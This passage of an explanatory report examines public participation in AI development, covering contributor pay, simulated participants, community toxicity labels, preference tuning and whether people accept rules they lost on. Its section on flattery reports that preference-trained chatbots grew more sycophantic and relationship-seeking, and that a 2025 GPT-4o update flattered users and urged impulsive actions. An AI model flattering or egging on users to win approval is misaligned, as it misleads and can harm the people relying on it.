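Participants bear some of the costs. In the Kenyan project's trials, an hour of recording yielded about 350 read sentences, but an hour of checked speech required 800 to 1,000. A speaker therefore had to record for more than two hours to earn $16, or about $5.60 to $7 an hour. The app also crashed, used a lot of mobile data and failed on some older phones.

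World Wide Dishes did not pay its contributors. The organisers wanted to pay but had no money for it, and some ambassadors became selective about whom they approached because they were asking friends and relatives to work for free. Community members wanted to use WhatsApp, so the organisers ran the groups from their personal accounts and lost the boundary between work and private life. They also held sessions to explain image licences, and one ambassador filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo whose networks couldn't load it.

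The ambassadors also risked their reputations, because contributors had joined partly out of trust in them. If a project disappoints its contributors, they will probably blame the person they know, and the next organiser will find it harder to recruit. In Kenya, many speakers didn't want to give their ID or phone numbers, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Wanzare and colleagues relied on respected local people to overcome these doubts.

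Hall and colleagues also worry about how contributors were recruited. Contributors knew that AI systems represented their food badly, and an invitation to fix this can sound like "participate or be excluded". A person who feels obliged to help is not giving their time entirely freely. Better data may not end the exclusion, because a company can ignore the dataset.

Organisers tend to ask the same communities repeatedly, because those communities already have networks and contacts. World Wide Dishes recruited through Masakhane, Aya and other groups whose members had already contributed to AI projects. Speakers of Dholuo had recorded material for at least two datasets before AfriVoices-KE, while more than 50 Kenyan languages have no public digital resources. Working with an established group saves money and often produces better data, but the same volunteers have to explain their culture again,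 and other communities remain missing from the data.

Some work also causes distress. Sama's labellers described lasting harm from reading about sexual violence, and the activists who labelled news reports of feminicide read about killings. A budget for such a project should include counselling and time off, whether or not the participants are employees.

### How well a model can imitate a participant

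Language models offer two cheaper substitutes. An AI rater judges answers by a written rule or by preferences it learned in training, as in Constitutional AI. A simulated participant is a model instructed to answer as a particular person, or kind of person, would. AI raters suit tasks where everyone should apply the same rule. They are less reliable where local knowledge matters, as Samiksha found when its AI raters barely agreed with Indian speakers about health advice.

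*PRISM-X* provides an unusually direct test of simulated participants, because it ran the same experiment with people and with a model. Each person compared four versions of a chatbot. The researchers then gave GPT-4o that person's demographic details, description of their values and written instructions for an ideal AI. GPT-4o read and ranked the person's four conversations in one version of the test, and held and ranked four conversations of its own in the other.

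Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures how far two rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four chatbots make six pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C, D and the simulator ranks them B, A, C, D, five pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, completely reversed rankings give −1, and random guesses average 0. The share of matching pairs in the table is calculated from tau.

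| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The 0.57 comes from comparing each person's ranking with the scores out of 100 they gave the same conversations in the same session. This is a generous standard, since people might contradict themselves more after a week. In the original PRISM data, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical answer from the same model 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The 0.11 is also a little unfair to the simulator, which ranked different conversations from the ones the person ranked.

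Across all 1,855 comparisons, the simulations still came close to people's overall preferences. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in a large sample, so even a slight tendency in the simulations to favour the more popular chatbots shows up in the total. The simulated results correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the strength of people's overall preference for each chatbot. Each correlation rests on only four chatbots, which makes the high figures less impressive. When given people's conversations, GPT-4o also put the top two in the wrong order.

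The order of the chatbots affected the simulator's choices far more than people's. In its own conversations, the simulator ranked the first chatbot best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last 7.2 per cent. People chose the first 24.1 per cent of the time and the last 28.6 per cent. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias did not favour any one chatbot overall.

Simulated people also raised different topics, often stock debates such as universal basic income, whereas real participants brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and recent news. The simulated conversations were much more alike than real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing. They were also more polite, which changed how the chatbots behaved. Chatbots tended to flatter more in their next reply after a real person became more flattering, but less after a simulated person did. A developer who tested a chatbot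 for flattery only on simulated users could therefore miss the problem.

### Newer models and more information

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models might do better. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, predicted 4,200 judgements by 32 trained annotators. Each annotator could prefer either of two answers or neither. The models saw up to eight of a person's earlier choices, sometimes with the person's spoken reasons. This improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, but accuracy in the main comparison was only 49 to 53 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

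The human annotators' majority choice matched an individual annotator's choice 77 to 80 per cent of the time. Each conversation had only about three annotators, so this figure is probably too high if the majority included the person's own vote. Spoken reasons helped the models most, while records of clicks and reading times often made them worse. People gave these reasons while watching replays of their work, which uses up some of the human time that a simulation is supposed to save.

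More background information doesn't solve the problem either. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes simulations of individuals based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.20. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a more favourable result, in which such simulations reached 87.7 per cent of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again. The two findings are compatible. If 80 per cent of people say yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80 per cent of the time, even though it can't identify who would say no.

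Models can also misjudge whole groups. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the pattern of human answers, compared with guessing that every answer is equally common. The best model closed about 40 per cent of the gap between that guess and the real pattern, and ten models did worse than the guess. The best was again Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these tests don't settle what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

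### When a simulation is enough

Simulation works best as a trial run before a study with real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated people predicted the rough trend but missed its strength and important details. It still recommends them as a cheap way to compare algorithms or prompts. A developer could use them to find a confusing question or discard a clearly worse chatbot before paying participants. They are a poor basis for choosing between two chatbots that people like almost equally.

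Researchers can also use simulations to supplement a real sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) contrasts this approach with the common practice of testing a simulation on one question and then trusting it on related ones. Suppose a simulator predicts that 70 per cent of a large population will prefer answer A. For a smaller sample of real people, it predicts 68 per cent, but only 58 per cent choose A. Subtracting this ten-point error from the 70 per cent prediction gives a corrected estimate of 60 per cent.

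Adding simulated answers to a human sample saves money only if the simulator predicts individuals well. If the human sample is random and the weighting is the best possible, unlimited simulated answers give the precision of a human sample 1 / (1 − r²) times as large, where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. A sample of 1,000 people would then be as precise as one of about 1,042 at r = 0.20, and one of nearly 2,000 at r = 0.70.

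The savings are limited, because simulation mainly replaces participants' pay, which was about £5,500 in PRISM-X. The researchers would still have had to design the study, run the models, analyse the results and recruit some real participants to check the simulation. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) bases the decision to trust, correct or abandon simulated answers on evidence from people about the particular question. That evidence is hardest to get for the groups that organisers struggle to recruit, and *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulations can flatten or caricature identity groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that even a close match with survey answers doesn't show that a simulation predicts what people will do.

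Some decisions need real people, however accurate simulations become. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that acts for a person from one that takes that person's place. People can correct their own agent or stop using it, but they may never learn that a researcher has simulated them. A simulation of Te Hiku's contributors might correctly predict that most would accept a company's offer for their recordings, but the real contributors would not have agreed to anything. If the company later broke its promises, the simulated contributors could not complain or withdraw.

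## What participation changes in the finished model

Organisers usually justify the expense of real participants by promising a better result. They promise four different benefits, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Promised benefit | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model handles more languages and catches more harms | The same model trained on equal amounts of data from the community and from outsiders |
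| More people like its answers | Blind choices between a model tuned on a varied group's feedback and one tuned on as much feedback from a narrow group |
| People accept its rules, including those they dislike | The same rules, presented at random as the work of the public or of the company |
| Participants gain something themselves | Participants and similar people who did not take part, before and after |

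The comparison in the first row hardly matters for a language with no usable recordings, because only its speakers can supply recordings. It matters much more for judgements about harm, which a developer could buy from anyone. Huang and colleagues found less social bias in a model trained on the public's rules than in one trained on Anthropic's, but they compared only one model of each kind.

### Community labels and outsiders' labels

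Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, came close to running the right test. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and had GPT-4o create further versions by adding an earlier comment and a reply. Then 828 Americans recruited through Prolific rated the 6,822 items for how toxic each would be to the group it concerned. Each item received six ratings, three from members of the group and three from people outside it.

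Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the items. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asians, however, they more often missed harm that members recognised. A filter trained on outsiders' labels could therefore delete harmless posts by the people it is supposed to protect, for instance when they use a reclaimed slur among themselves.

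Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same small Llama model on different sets of labels. Accuracy in the table is the model's agreement with group members' labels on 669 items it had not seen.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Members' labels did best, but only by about 19 test items over outsiders' labels and two over the mixed panel's. Outsiders' labels alone delivered nearly three-quarters of the improvement. The test also favoured members because it used their own labels as the standard. That choice is defensible, since the posts were about them, but it means the experiment mainly shows how well outsiders can stand in for members, which is fairly well on average but badly in particular cases.

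Members of a group don't all agree either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises comparisons of insiders with outsiders for treating all people of colour, for example, as if they experienced hate in the same way. Outsiders don't always overreact, since *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that people tended mildly to rate hate against their own group as worse than others did. The findings may differ because Suvarna and colleagues asked how a post would affect the target group, so outsiders had to guess and may have been overly cautious. A developer can't fix outsiders' labels by making the filter more lenient, because the labels are too harsh for some groups and too lenient for others.

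### The argument that participation improves the science

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, make a broader argument. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses. They had both met scientists who thought that involving affected people was ethically right but would make research worse. They reply that it can improve the testing of AI systems in five ways:

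- **Equipoise.** People who disagree about a system commit to a shared test and agree to accept the result.
- **Measurement.** People who know the situation can tell researchers when they are measuring the wrong thing.
- **Explanation.** They can help to work out why a system produces the results it does.
- **Inference.** They can help to find and correct bias in the data behind a prediction.
- **Interpretation.** They can see meanings in the findings that researchers miss.

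The best case is a project on complaints against the Chicago police. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* describes how the police had published only their own summaries until a judge ordered them in 2020 to release the full text. The Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, recruited hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise complaints. It then worked with HRDAG to train a model on the volunteers' labels, and the model categorised the rest. Volunteers classed some incidents as sexual assault or rape that the police had summarised as, for example, improper searches. They also noticed how many people complained that the police had done nothing about a missing relative. Two researchers followed this up in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

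The volunteers clearly corrected the record, but their membership in the affected community may not be the reason. The police had an interest in making complaints look minor, and the volunteers had the full text. Paid law students with the same documents might have found the same assaults, but would perhaps have been less likely to see a pattern in the missing-person complaints, since nobody would have asked them to look for one.

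The other cases give weaker support. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) uses the example of researchers who measure patients' health by what their care costs. Patients or nurses could point out that costs can also fall because people have stopped going to the doctor, but experts can notice this too. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and other academics compared the scores from an algorithm that American hospitals were using with medical records, and found this same mistake. The remaining case is a tool that scores families reported to the child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union found that it unfairly rated some families as high risk. This is good evidence for letting outside statisticians examine such tools, but it doesn't separate the public's contribution from the statisticians'.

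Price's organisation worked on both the Chicago and the Allegheny cases, and people who write about their own projects naturally choose successful ones. The cases still refute the belief that public involvement must spoil the science, because one good counterexample is enough. To show that it usually improves the science, somebody would have to compare projects that involved the public, including those where the volunteers found nothing, with similar projects that didn't.

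### A blind test of four models

Finding errors is one thing, and producing answers that people prefer is another. In *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, returned in September 2025 to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- **Baseline:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, unchanged.
- **Pooled:** the same model after direct preference optimisation on the ratings that all the PRISM participants had given in 2023.
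- **Personalised:** the same model trained on the same ratings, but with a short numerical code for each person, which it learned from that person's ratings and used when answering them.
- **Prompted:** an unchanged Llama model with a written description of the person, either just their demographic details or those plus a summary of their preferences.

Each participant wrote an opening message on each of four topics, saw one answer from every chatbot and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four chatbots for at least two minutes and scored each conversation out of 100.

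| Model | Picked first after one answer | Score after the conversation, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Baseline | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

If people chose at random, each model would be picked 25 per cent of the time. The two models trained on PRISM ratings did better than the baseline on every topic, including emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Personal tuning scored only about 1.5 points higher than training on pooled ratings. People who want contradictory things from a chatbot evidently still agree on enough for a model to learn from their pooled ratings.

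The written descriptions made the results worse, mainly because the prompted models gave shorter answers. The larger commercial models most people use would probably handle such a description better.

The experiment can't show that PRISM's diversity caused the pooled model's success, because the researchers did not train another model on the same number of ratings from a narrow group, such as white American graduates. Any careful ratings might have helped as much. The small Llama model may also have learned from the answers themselves, because some came from the strongest models of 2023. Every judge had supplied some of the training data, so it is unknown whether other people would like the result.

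Ali and colleagues did hold the number of ratings equal when they compared models trained on different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Conservative and Black raters had judged the original answers more generously, so their feedback may have given the models less reason to change. These differences are modest, and they come from comparing one narrow group with another. Neither study compared a narrow group with a mixed one.

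*PRISM-X* suggests that people's input stays useful for a while. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of its participants who used language models every day rose from 5 to 32 per cent. Yet when the researchers showed participants the instructions they had written for an ideal AI two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected what they wanted.

### Learning to flatter

Training on ratings also made the models write longer answers, which nobody had asked for. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the baseline, and each extra 100 characters raised an answer's odds of being picked by 57 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear lead over the baseline, but the pooled model lost much of its advantage.

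The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattering people, agreeing too readily and avoiding disagreement) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, such as claiming to share a user's experiences or acting like a friend. They also scored 0.46 higher on giving specific answers, which is an improvement.

Participants gave higher scores to conversations with more sycophancy, relationship-seeking or specificity. At equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a score 2.25 points higher, each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11 points, and each point of specificity with 4.88 points. On average, the two trained models scored about 6.9 points higher than the other two. If the traits caused the higher scores, the added sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for about 1.8 of those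 points (0.50 × 2.25 + 0.63 × 1.11) and the added specificity for about 2.2. So perhaps a quarter of the improvement came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may be bad for people in the long run.

OpenAI had already met this problem on a far larger scale. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

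OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a similar reason. It had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed, because the company changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

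Recruiting a more varied group of raters would not have prevented the model's sycophancy. Variety helps when people want different things, because one group's tastes can balance another's. But most people enjoy agreement, so adding raters only strengthens the preference for it in the ratings. Written rules have an advantage here because people who would vote for a rule against sycophancy, like the one already in OpenAI's Model Spec, may still click on an answer that flatters them. A developer could also ask people again a week later whether the advice had helped.

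### Whether the losers accept the result

A model can't follow everyone's rules, so some users will always have to live with rules they dislike. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. If helping to write a chatbot's rules increases that willingness, participation would be valuable even when it changes none of the rules.

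The best evidence comes from politics. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a universal basic income, then described to each person an imaginary decision that went against their answer. The descriptions varied at random in whether a citizens' assembly had first advised on the question, and in whether parliament or voters in a referendum made the final decision. People then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

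| Feature of the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice was rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly made people more willing to accept a decision they opposed mainly when the authorities followed its recommendation. This matters for companies that consult the public but keep the final decision. For example, OpenAI refused some people's request for tailored political messages, and the Irish evidence suggests that having been consulted would do little to reconcile them to the refusal. Who takes part also matters to people who don't. In another experiment, with 1,308 people, Germann again found that an assembly could make a process seem considerably more legitimate, but warned about even minor biases in its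 membership.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, looked more closely at what persuades people who lose a vote. They had 181 Americans vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told everyone that each decision had gone against them. An AI had interviewed about half of them for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of where other people stood, with recordings of those people explaining their experiences.

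People who had been interviewed felt more heard, but they did not trust the decision significantly more. Seeing other people's reasons raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.2 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and so took losing harder. One participant said that when a vote went the right way, "they must have listened".

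Most feedback projects resemble the interview without the display, because a rater compares answers alone and never learns what other raters chose or why. Showing raters each other's reasons would take little extra work. But trust rose in the experiment even though the decisions were invented and the researchers had selected the displayed profiles to match them. A company could therefore use the same method to get people to accept rules they had no part in choosing.

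People don't automatically see ordinary users as legitimate judges. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and randomly attributed each one to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the expert panel's legitimacy 1.7 points higher than the jury's, on a scale with a range of 20. Some worried that jurors would impose their own opinions or that nobody would vet them. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it, and could shift the score by 7.4 points.

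None of these experiments concerned the rules of a language model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) comes closer. It compares a Polis exercise like Anthropic's with a method that maps people's values in a "moral graph". Participants who used the moral graph method were more likely to trust the process and to feel that it had captured what they cared about. But the researchers surveyed only participants, and asked them about the collected values before any model had been trained on them. In health research, *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* notes that little work has gone into developing AI together with the public, and lists the effect of doing so on acceptance among the questions still to study. A developer could test this fairly easily by showing users the same refusal with different accounts of who wrote the rule behind it.

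### What participants take away

People who join citizens' assemblies often benefit. Germann and colleagues cite studies in which members became better informed, reasoned less selectively and felt that others took their views seriously, which increased their trust in politics. Someone who spends an hour alone rating chatbot answers is unlikely to gain as much.

Participants' reports of what they learned should be treated with some caution. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people who had talked to the AI interviewer said they had learned more about the policies and about other participants, even though the interviewer had only asked them about themselves. They may have clarified their own opinions, which is useful, but a project that surveyed its volunteers afterwards could easily report this as education. New skills are easier to verify, as with the Masakhane volunteers who learned to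 train translation models.

A better chatbot is a smaller reward for taking part than it sounds. *PRISM-X* asked people what they would hypothetically pay for a week's use of different models, and they valued the one tuned to their own ratings at only 10 cents more than the one tuned to everybody's.
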